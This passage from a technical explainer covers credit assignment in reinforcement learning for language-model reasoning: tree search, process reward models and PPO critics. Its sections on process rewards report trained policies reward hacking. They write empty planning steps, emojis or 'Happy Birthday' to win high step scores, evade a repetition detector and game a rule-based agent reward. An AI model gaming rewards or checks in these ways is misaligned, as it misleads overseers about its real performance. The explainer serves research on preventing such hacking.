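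Value-guided search also needed substantially less computation than majority voting to reach the same accuracy. The value model uses well under 1% of the computation, because it scores a solution only once per block. Solutions were 12% shorter on average, at 11,219 tokens instead of 12,793. Up to half of the small policy's ordinary attempts hit the length limit before finishing, so part of the gain may come from dropping attempts that would have hit this limit.

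Choosing blocks at random, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy, so the value model helped guide the search. It made very few decisions, because a solution of 11,219 tokens spans fewer than three full blocks. Shorter blocks gave worse results. The experiment therefore supports occasional checks on long reasoning more strongly than scoring every line.

### Monte Carlo tree search and DeepSeek's attempt

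Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, keeps all of them in a tree and can go back. Each cycle selects a partial solution, adds possible next steps, estimates how well the attempt will turn out, and updates the average result of every step on the path. A common rule for selecting a branch $s$ is to take the one with the highest

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N(s)}}$$

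where $Q(s)$ is the branch's average result so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. After ten visits, suppose one branch has averaged 0.75 over eight and another 0.60 over two. With $c = 0.5$, they score about 1.02 and 1.14, so the search tries the second again in case its low average was bad luck.

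DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used MCTS in training as well as in play. Search guided by value estimates found better moves than the policy did alone. Training on the resulting games improved both the policy and the value estimates, which made the next search stronger.

DeepSeek tried to build the same loop for reasoning, as described in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Its researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could use them as units. They then used MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, to find answers to a collection of questions. They trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs and repeated the process.

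The first obstacle was the size of the search space. A chess position typically has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The researchers limited how many times the search could extend each node of the tree, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, the best solution among the branches it had. If the limit is four and the model writes the necessary step only 5% of the time, all four continuations miss it in 81% of cases, and searching further down those branches doesn't recover the missing step.

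The second obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search. Its errors affect the quality of the generated text, which becomes the training data for the next round. DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train a value model that was accurate at the level of individual steps. AlphaGo Zero's progress had depended on steadily improving value estimates, which DeepSeek could not reproduce for text.

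DeepSeek concluded that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve answers at inference, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own search remains a significant challenge. DeepSeek gives no measurements from its attempt and says the failure doesn't mean the method can't work. Other experiments suggest that larger trees don't solve the problem. Li and colleagues got their best MCTS results with about five branches per node and a depth of three to five steps, and accuracy fell when they made the tree wider or deeper.

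### Tree search inside training

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses MCTS within reinforcement learning, without a learned value model. The search runs each attempt to its end, checks the final answer, and passes a score back along the path: +1 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is incorrect or incomplete. If no attempt succeeds, it uses the wrong attempt in which the policy was most confident. The scores accumulated at each step then replace the single advantage that all tokens in a GRPO rollout would otherwise share.

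These scores give later steps a larger share of the result and do not estimate the chance of success. In a 20-step solution, the first step gets a weight of 0.1, the tenth 0.5 and the last 1, so an early insight that decides the outcome gets little credit.

To save computation, Wu and colleagues searched only on problems that the policy solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, and reused correct solutions from earlier rounds. The search compared all unfinished branches in the tree and extended the most promising one, instead of starting from the root each time.

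One experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through about 24,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and averaged 61.70% on six mathematics tests. Fifty more training steps with tree search took 330 GPU hours and raised the average to 62.95%. Ordinary training raised it to 61.78% in about the same time, and to only 62.02% after 1,883 GPU hours.

The details of the method mattered more than the use of tree search itself. A basic version of the search lowered accuracy to 60.27%. A new rule for passing results back through the tree, with one score for the whole attempt, raised it to 61.38%, and scoring each step separately raised it to 61.85%. The rest of the gain came from normalizing the advantages and from how the search chose which branch to extend. Wu and colleagues checked real answers, so they avoided the value model that had limited DeepSeek. However,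 they tested the method on only one small model and only on problems with answers a program can check.

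## Training on process rewards and why it struggled at scale

DeepSeek also tried process reward models early in its work on R1, but left them out of the final training. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole pipeline.

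DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking sampled answers and useful in guided search. In its large reinforcement learning runs, however, it judged the benefit too small for the extra computation. It added that its failure doesn't mean the approach can't work. Its one-paragraph account gives no figures and omits the size of the models, the source of the step labels, how the scores entered the reward, and the effect on accuracy. Other researchers can therefore test its three objections, but they can't check its conclusion that the benefit was too small.

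The difficulties described earlier with dividing and labelling steps support the first two objections, at least for scores that measure correctness. A developer can avoid both problems by scoring tokens or an agent's turns instead of steps, and by measuring something other than correctness. The third objection is harder to avoid because it applies to any learned score that the policy can influence.

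### How policies exploited step scores

Gao and colleagues tested step scores by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO. Their process reward model started from the same model and learned from hard Monte Carlo labels, based on eight completions per step by a 7-billion-parameter model. The combined reward gave 5 points for a correct answer and added each step score in full, so five well-scored steps added nearly as much as a correct answer.

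The table shows accuracy on MATH when the trained model always writes its most likely next token. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Correct answer and normalized step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
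| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both changes | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because the answer check already supplied the same information more accurately. The step scores harmed training. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without finding a pattern or a formula, and these scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps containing a single word or an emoji. Some of these scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but the step scores were summed, so even a low positive score raised the total.

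Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, only delayed the decline. Gao and colleagues also tested other common remedies on solutions they had padded with nonsense or repeated steps. Penalizing each step by a constant, or dividing the total by the number of steps, could still give a padded solution a higher reward than the original.

Their first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero:

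$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step then gets no reward and a bad step gets a negative one, so the policy can gain only by avoiding bad steps. The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step score because the answer check covers it, and the step before it keeps its whole score. The rewards from any step onward therefore add up to that step's own score, because the later steps' scores cancel.

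The rollout that first writes 53 and later reaches 47 shows the effect. The table gives the credit each step receives from step scores, before adding the answer reward and subtracting a baseline. Clip uses an illustrative threshold of 0.90.

| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.95 | 2.90 | −0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2: 20 multiples of 5 | 0.95 | 1.95 | −0.85 | 0.95 |
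| 3: the answer is 53 | 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4: the answer is 47 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

With a plain sum, a step's credit depends mostly on how many steps follow it, and the false step gets slightly more than its correction. Clip penalizes the false step and every step before it. Delta singles out the false step but gives the last step no credit, which leaves some incentive to delay finishing. Applying Clip before Delta removes that incentive, because good steps then get no credit either.

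Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts step scores in the opposite order. Shaping changes a step's credit only by an amount that depends on the text before that step, whereas Delta includes the step's own score in the credit and so can change which solutions training favors.

Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding Clip and Delta changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. With ordinary random sampling of tokens, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points. The remedies therefore prevented the damage, but the remaining benefit was small.

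Cheng and colleagues used a better scorer and changed how training combined its scores. Their process reward model learned from the human labels in PRM800K and scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a good result for an open model at the time. They used it to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the scores, training collapsed for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at update 25. By update 80, the model's average on five competition mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

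Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum by reweighting each score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i$$

When the temperature $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. That step and the steps before it get the minimum score as credit, and later steps get almost none. In the example above, steps 1 to 3 would get about 0.05 and the correction would get about 0. This way of assigning credit suits short solutions better than reasoning in which the model often repairs its mistakes.

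With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the updates needed with answer checks alone. Across five tests, the best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from each run averaged 49.3% with process rewards alone, 48.3% with answer checks alone, and 53.3% with process rewards plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Nearly all of the combined method's advantage came from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the others scored 60.0%. On the other four tests, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%. Combining the rewards improved the two other models more evenly across the tests.

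The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. In the run with process rewards alone, the scorer's rewards kept rising at update 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same failure in every such run. They describe three ways in which policies exploited the scores:

- With summed scores, the policy wrote plans without carrying them out, because planning steps scored higher than calculations.
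- With a baseline that penalized solutions for having many steps, it put everything into one very long step.
- With the minimum, it eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it rated these harmless openings highly without knowing that no solution would follow.

Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented the last failure, but not the collapse involving repetitive solutions described earlier, which happened in a run with doubled process rewards. Treating the repetitive solutions as wrong hardly helped, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

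### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues reward a step for its progress, measured as its advantage under a second policy, the prover, which would continue the solution in place of the policy being trained. The credit for taking step $a$ after text $s$ is

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. In practice the final answer supplies the first term, and a trained model predicts the second.

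The prover has to differ from the policy, because otherwise subtracting the baseline $V^\pi(s)$ would leave $(1+\alpha)A^\pi(s,a)$, which is the ordinary update made larger. The prover also can't be too strong or too weak, or its advantages won't distinguish the steps, as the earlier example with two equations showed. Setlur and colleagues prove that a good prover's advantages vary among the steps the policy might write and don't conflict too much with the policy's own advantages.

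Best-of-K versions of the policy can meet these conditions. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 20% of the time after another, a gap of 15 percentage points. A prover that samples four solutions and always recognizes a correct one succeeds about 19% and 59% of the time after those steps, so the gap grows to 40 points. With 100 samples, the prover succeeds more than 99% of the time after either step, and the gap nearly disappears.

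The method depends on crediting each step only for its own progress. If training summed the prover's advantages over all remaining steps, the sum would telescope and the prover would supply only a baseline, as in potential-based shaping.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Progress rewards improved test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model needed only a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy it reached with outcome rewards. They put the earlier gain from process rewards in *DeepSeekMath* at only 1–2%. The policies trained on progress also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. One likely reason is that a useful step earns credit even when the rest of the solution fails.

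The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies, including the larger one. Both policies surpassed their provers within a few updates, but the fixed progress model kept helping. A scorer based on an outdated policy can therefore still be useful, at least in runs of this size.

### Updating the scorer from final answers

PRIME, by contrast, retrains the scorer throughout the run. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same objections as DeepSeek. Steps are hard to define, wrong steps can help by ruling out an approach, and the scorer must be updated as the policy changes to avoid reward hacking. Existing ways of labelling steps by sampling completions need about ten times as many rollouts, which is too much computation to repeat during training.

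Their solution comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which derives token scores from a model trained only on outcomes. The scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and a fixed copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as a reference. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

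where $y_{<t}$ is the earlier text, including the problem, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that correct solutions get a high total and wrong ones a low total.

Suppose that after "33" in step 3 of the example, the reference model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.40 and the scorer gives it 0.20. The token's reward is then $\beta \log 0.5$, or about $-0.69\beta$. If the reference model gives "But" at the start of the correction a probability of 0.10 and the scorer gives it 0.30, that token's reward is about $+1.10\beta$. No one has to label either token as right or wrong, because the scorer learns which tokens are more common in solutions that succeed.

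In each round, the policy samples several solutions and a program checks their answers. The scorer trains on the checked solutions, and the policy then trains on both the token rewards and the outcome reward. Because the scorer and policy start from the same model, PRIME doesn't need step labels or a separate reward-model training stage.

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and improved results on challenging mathematics problems by 6.9%. They found that updating the scorer during training was essential. Cheng and colleagues compared complete training recipes and found a smaller difference. On their five tests, the PRIME model averaged 48.9%, while a model trained from the same base with answer checks alone averaged 48.0%. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison does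 not isolate the effect of the token rewards.

EurusPRM, which derives its step scores the same way, did poorly at locating errors on ProcessBench. A score may therefore help training even if it is poor at identifying the first wrong step.

### Step scores without step labels

Two methods from 2026 work without a process reward model trained for the task. One of them, *ProcessThinker* (2026), uses each step's Monte Carlo success rate directly as its reward, so the policy has no learned scorer to exploit. The method improved Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that accepts images, video and text, on four tests of video reasoning. The gains were largest when training emphasized the process rewards. However, the extra completions needed to estimate the success rates take a lot of compute, which can cancel the benefit of needing less data. The rewards are also noisy and depend on how the method divides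 an attempt into steps.

The second method, DM-PRM, queries an existing model about each step. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as an agent on two tasks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld has household chores described in text, such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a specified product.

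The credit problem is easier to divide into steps for agents, because each turn contains one action and its result. But early in training, agents often fail every attempt at a task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 groups on ALFWorld and in 14 of the 16 on WebShop. Outcome rewards provide no information about which actions helped in those groups.

Jev reads the log of an attempt, including whether it succeeded, and gives the probability $p_k$ that each step made progress. DM-PRM compares this with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for all attempts at the same task, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

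$$A_k = A_k^{\text{RL}} + w\,\frac{p_k-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

The weight $w$ was 1 for ALFWorld and 0.3 for WebShop. As in Setlur and colleagues' method, a step gets credit only for its own score.

Adding DM-PRM to GRPO raised success on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms seen during training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new ones. On WebShop, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%. The gains were smaller when DM-PRM was added to GiGPO, which already assigns credit to steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same state. With GiGPO, success rose from 86.3% to 91.3% in ALFWorld rooms seen during training and from 66.1% to 69.6% on WebShop.

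The choice of baseline mattered on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored worse than searches. When the researchers compared every action with the same average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less, even though it can't succeed without buying. They solved this by comparing purchases only with purchases and searches only with searches, so the score no longer favored one kind of action over another.

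They also replaced Jev with a simple rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one with the same result. The agent exploited the rule by looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. After 60 rounds on ALFWorld, it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for ordinary GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

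Scoring took under 2% of training time and cost less than $20 per run. The agent also finished its tasks in fewer steps, so training on ALFWorld took less time overall than with GRPO. However, Jev is a closed model with unknown training data, and part of the gain may come from its knowledge of the tasks. Fan and colleagues also note that their credit is not potential-based shaping, so it could change which behavior the agent learns.

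### Why large runs did without process rewards

The published successes are all much smaller than DeepSeek's main run, which trained a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token.

| Work | Policy size | Task | Result compared with outcome rewards alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | Mathematics | −0.4 to +0.9 points on MATH |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.5 and 7 billion | Mathematics | +2.7 to +5.0 points with both rewards |
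| Setlur and colleagues | 2 and 9 billion | Mathematics | More than 7% higher accuracy |
| Cui and colleagues | 7 billion | Mathematics and programming | 6.9% improvement on hard mathematics |
| *ProcessThinker* | 8 billion | Video reasoning | Larger gains with more weight on process rewards |
| Fan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Household and shopping agents | +23.7 points on ALFWorld, +13.1 on WebShop |

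Results from small experiments may not hold in larger ones. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on outcomes with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. It saw substantial gains after moving to models of 32 billion or more. Size was not the only factor, since a long run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. A process reward that helps a weak policy find its first correct solutions may add little to a policy that already finds many.

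Misuse of the scores is the best explanation for the sudden collapses. Gao et al. and Cheng et al. each kept the same kind of scorer and avoided an early collapse by changing how training used it. The methods that worked also avoid summing positive scores without limit. Delta, progress rewards and DM-PRM count only a step's own score, PURE uses the lowest score, and PRIME's token rewards can be negative and add up to one verdict on the solution. Misuse doesn't explain why the benefit was sometimes so small once training used the scores properly. It is unclear whether DeepSeek made this mistake, because it did not publish its reward formula.

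Bad labels probably matter less, since Cheng and colleagues' scorer learned from human labels and training still failed when its scores were summed. Better scorers help somewhat. The model in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* beat Qwen's process reward model by an average of 5.6% in beam search, but by only 2.1% when used to train a policy. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge scorers by the policies they produce, which most methods for training process reward models do not consider.

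The evidence on outdated scorers is mixed. PRIME depended on updating its scorer, and PURE's fixed scorer eventually failed when it was the only source of reward. But fixed scorers kept working for Setlur and colleagues and for Fan and colleagues, who also rewarded final outcomes. These runs were short: 150 rounds for DM-PRM and up to 1,000 updates for PURE. DeepSeek trained for thousands of updates and warned that a policy can move far from its starting point over that time. A fixed scorer would then have to score text very different from its training data, and the policy would have more time to learn to exploit the scorer's errors.

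DeepSeek's own explanation was the extra computation that process rewards require. The efficiency gains reported for progress rewards, PURE and PRIME are measured in samples or updates, which leaves out some of the computation needed to label steps and run the scorer. Long reasoning adds to this computation, especially with Monte Carlo labels. Fan and colleagues did measure total training time and found a saving, but their agents took at most 50 short turns per task.

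The extra work of process rewards is hardest to justify where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek needed no step labels to train R1, and its large policies succeeded often enough to learn from outcomes. For mathematics and programming, this is the most plausible reason to leave process rewards out, even if well-designed ones would have helped a little. The case for them is stronger when nearly every attempt fails, as in the first rounds of DM-PRM.

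The case for process rewards may also be stronger when no program can check the result. DeepSeek found that fixed rules, and language models that compare an answer with a known solution, were robust against reward hacking, but that comparison with a known solution did not generalize well to open-ended tasks such as long-form writing. *R2-Write* (2026) rewarded a writing model for useful reflection and revision in its reasoning. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this improved the quality of the reflections and shortened the reasoning by 20% without losing the gains in writing. However, rewarding how reasoning reads can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar risk, that a policy learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

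## How a token-level value function works and why it was dropped

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a critic to predict the final reward, which lets training divide credit within an attempt without step labels. PPO was the usual way to train language models from human feedback, but in 2024 developers began leaving out the critic because it uses about as much memory as the policy and is hard to train well. PPO's default settings also failed on long reasoning.

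### Training the critic

A critic is usually a copy of a language model whose output layer gives a single number, as in many process reward models. It reads a finished rollout once and makes a prediction at every token, based only on the text up to that point.

Training minimizes the squared difference between these predictions and what actually happened. Kazemnejad and colleagues write the loss as

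$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{2}\left(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the critic's parameters, $T$ is the number of tokens and $G_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onward. If the only reward is for the final answer, the target is 1 at every token of a correct rollout and 0 at every token of a wrong one.

The critic learns from the same crude labels as the earliest verifiers, 1 for success and 0 for failure, but training with squared error teaches it to predict probabilities. In the running example, the rollouts that end at 47 and at 53 share their first three steps. If 45% of attempts succeed after step 3, the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ at that point is $0.45(1-v)^2 + 0.55v^2$, which is lowest at the true value, $v = 0.45$. In practice, the same long text almost never appears twice, so the critic has to learn from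 similar texts.

PPO trains the two networks in a repeating cycle:

1. The policy writes a batch of rollouts, and a program or a reward model scores them.
2. The critic predicts the final reward at every token.
3. A formula called Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) combines the scores and predictions into an advantage for each token.
4. The policy trains on the advantages, and the critic trains on the scores.

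PPO's limit on repeated updates from one batch comes from the expression it maximizes for each token:

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. Setting $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives the 20% limit described earlier. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

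The critic also has to keep up with a policy that changes after every batch. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore updated the critic in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* 12 times for each policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate.

### Critics in training from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT. A reward model trained on people's rankings of responses scored each finished response. The policy also received a small penalty at every token for drifting from its starting point. Responses were at most about 1,000 tokens long.

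The InstructGPT policies had between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters, but all of them used a 6-billion-parameter critic that started as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic. Using a reward model and critic of that size would also have required much more computation. A critic can therefore be much smaller than the policy, at least for short responses.

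Initializing the critic from a reward model and setting GAE's parameter $\lambda$ to 0.95 became common. Both later caused problems with long reasoning.

### How GAE assigns credit

GAE starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each action, plus any reward received there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

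Here $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$, and the value after the last action is 0. The advantage is $\delta_t$ plus a share of every later $\delta$, with smaller shares for actions further ahead. With $\gamma = 1$, a program can compute advantages backward from the end of the attempt using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

The table applies this to the rollout that ends at 47, treating each step as one action and assuming an accurate critic. The GRPO column shows credit before normalization.

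| Part of the attempt | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=1$ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 33 multiples of 3 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Step 2: 20 multiples of 5 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Step 3: the answer is 53 | −0.35 | −0.09 | +0.17 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Step 4: the answer is 47 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.55 | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| Ending the attempt | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.30 |

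As before, the false total gets a credit of −0.35 at $\lambda = 0$, where credit is the change in value, and +0.20 at $\lambda = 1$, where credit depends on the attempt's real outcome.

At intermediate settings of $\lambda$, GAE is a weighted average of estimates made by looking different numbers of actions ahead, as Schulman and colleagues show. For step 3, looking one action ahead gives 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35. Looking two ahead includes the correction and gives 0.95 − 0.80 = +0.15, and looking three ahead reaches the final reward and gives +0.20. At $\lambda = 0.95$, these three estimates have weights of 5%, 4.75% and 90.25%, so their weighted average is +0.17.

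Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but can add bias, as the earlier example of a faulty critic showed. At $\lambda = 1$, the false step's credit averages to the correct −0.35 but has a standard deviation of about 0.50, so estimating the average to within 0.05 takes about 100 attempts that pass through the same mistake. At $\lambda = 0$, one attempt is enough if the critic is exact, but if the critic is wrong, more attempts don't correct its error.

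Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 also reduces noise, but Schulman and colleagues show that it adds bias even when the critic is exact. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the reward for a correct answer 5,000 tokens away shrinks to less than 1% of its full value. Hu and colleagues found that values below 1 shortened responses and limited final performance. InstructGPT's training used no discount either.

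### Why the default settings failed on long reasoning

The table above treats each step as one action, but PPO normally applies $\lambda$ at every token. The weight of the final reward then falls quickly with distance:

| Tokens until the reward | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

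If the correction in the running example came 100 tokens after the false total, it would add only 0.006 × 0.50 = 0.003 to the mistake's credit at $\lambda = 0.95$. The mistake would get almost exactly −0.35, as it does at $\lambda = 0$, which helps only if the critic is accurate.

The same decay affects the critic's training. In many implementations, the critic's target is its current prediction plus the GAE advantage. This sum equals the real outcome only at $\lambda = 1$. Suppose a new critic predicts 0.50 everywhere and an attempt succeeds. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target 100 tokens before the end is about 0.503, compared with 1 at $\lambda = 1$, so the critic learns almost nothing there from the success. Earlier targets can still improve over many updates as later predictions improve, but this is slow and adds the critic's errors to the targets.

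The default of 0.95 came from simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an attempt and their sum is noisy. In reasoning tasks, the model usually gets one reward at the end, so there is less noise to remove, and the reward must be passed back over many more steps.

### Two repairs from ByteDance

Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance studied the failure in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With PPO's default settings, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

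They traced part of the problem to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished text. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.70 throughout a response, but the critic's prediction climbs from 0.20 to 0.70 as the response gets longer. Every token then appears to improve the attempt. GAE adds up these false improvements over the tokens that follow, so early tokens get more undeserved credit than those near the end.

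Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern in the advantages and concluded that it made the policy favor shorter responses. The answer checker scored only the final answer, so it was unlikely to have rewarded brevity. They explain in less detail how the extra credit shortens responses, but response length stopped collapsing once they corrected the critic's initialization.

Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) changes PPO in two ways. Before the main run, it keeps the policy fixed and trains the critic on real outcomes from that policy's responses. During the main run, it uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets but a lower value, normally 0.95, for the policy's advantages. The critic thus learns from real outcomes without mixing in its own estimates, while the policy still gets less noisy updates.

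The table shows accuracy on AIME problems. The context length limits how much text the model can use.

| Method | 8,000-token context | 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 5.6% | n/a |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 29.4% | n/a |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares the default at the shorter length with VC-PPO at the longer one. At 8,000 tokens, the two changes raised accuracy by 36.3 points. VC-PPO also beat GRPO at both lengths on mathematics, which made up most of the training data. At the longer length, the two methods scored about the same on science questions (48.8% for VC-PPO and 49.4% for GRPO) and programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%).

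The contribution of each change is less clear. In a separate test of the policy's $\lambda$, with the critic's fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% at 0.90, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The last figure matches the one for VC-PPO without separate $\lambda$ values, so that version probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it already included the repair to the critic's targets, and the final 12.5 points came from lowering $\lambda$ for the policy. In that case, no published figure shows the effect of pretraining the critic by itself.

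In another comparison, accuracy rose from 20.6% after 50 pretraining steps to 30.1% after 100, then fell to 25.1% after 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted with longer training. They also conclude that the critic and policy benefit from different settings because a critic tolerates noisy targets better than a policy tolerates noisy advantages.

The VC-PPO paper argues that using a different $\lambda$ for the critic adds no bias to the policy's updates. However, its derivation removes only the prediction used as a baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's later predictions remain in the advantage, so VC-PPO still needs them to be reasonably accurate.

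### PPO without the default settings

Hu and colleagues, at StepFun and Tsinghua University, found a simpler solution. They used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks and started the critic from the base language model instead of a reward model. Training was stable for models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated, and response lengths became unstable. This is evidence that $\lambda = 0.95$ causes problems even without the bias that comes from starting the critic from a reward model.

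Hu and colleagues used PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME. A model that DeepSeek trained from the same base with GRPO scored 47.0%, so PPO could produce long reasoning about as well as GRPO did. Hu and colleagues report needing only a tenth as many training steps, although the teams used different data and a training step can contain any number of rollouts.

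The two PPO teams disagree about the policy's $\lambda$. Yuan and colleagues got much worse results with $\lambda = 1$ than with $\lambda = 0.95$. The amount of data in each update may partly explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 rollouts per step, which would average out much of the noise that a lower $\lambda$ removes.

### DeepSeek's comparison of PPO and GRPO

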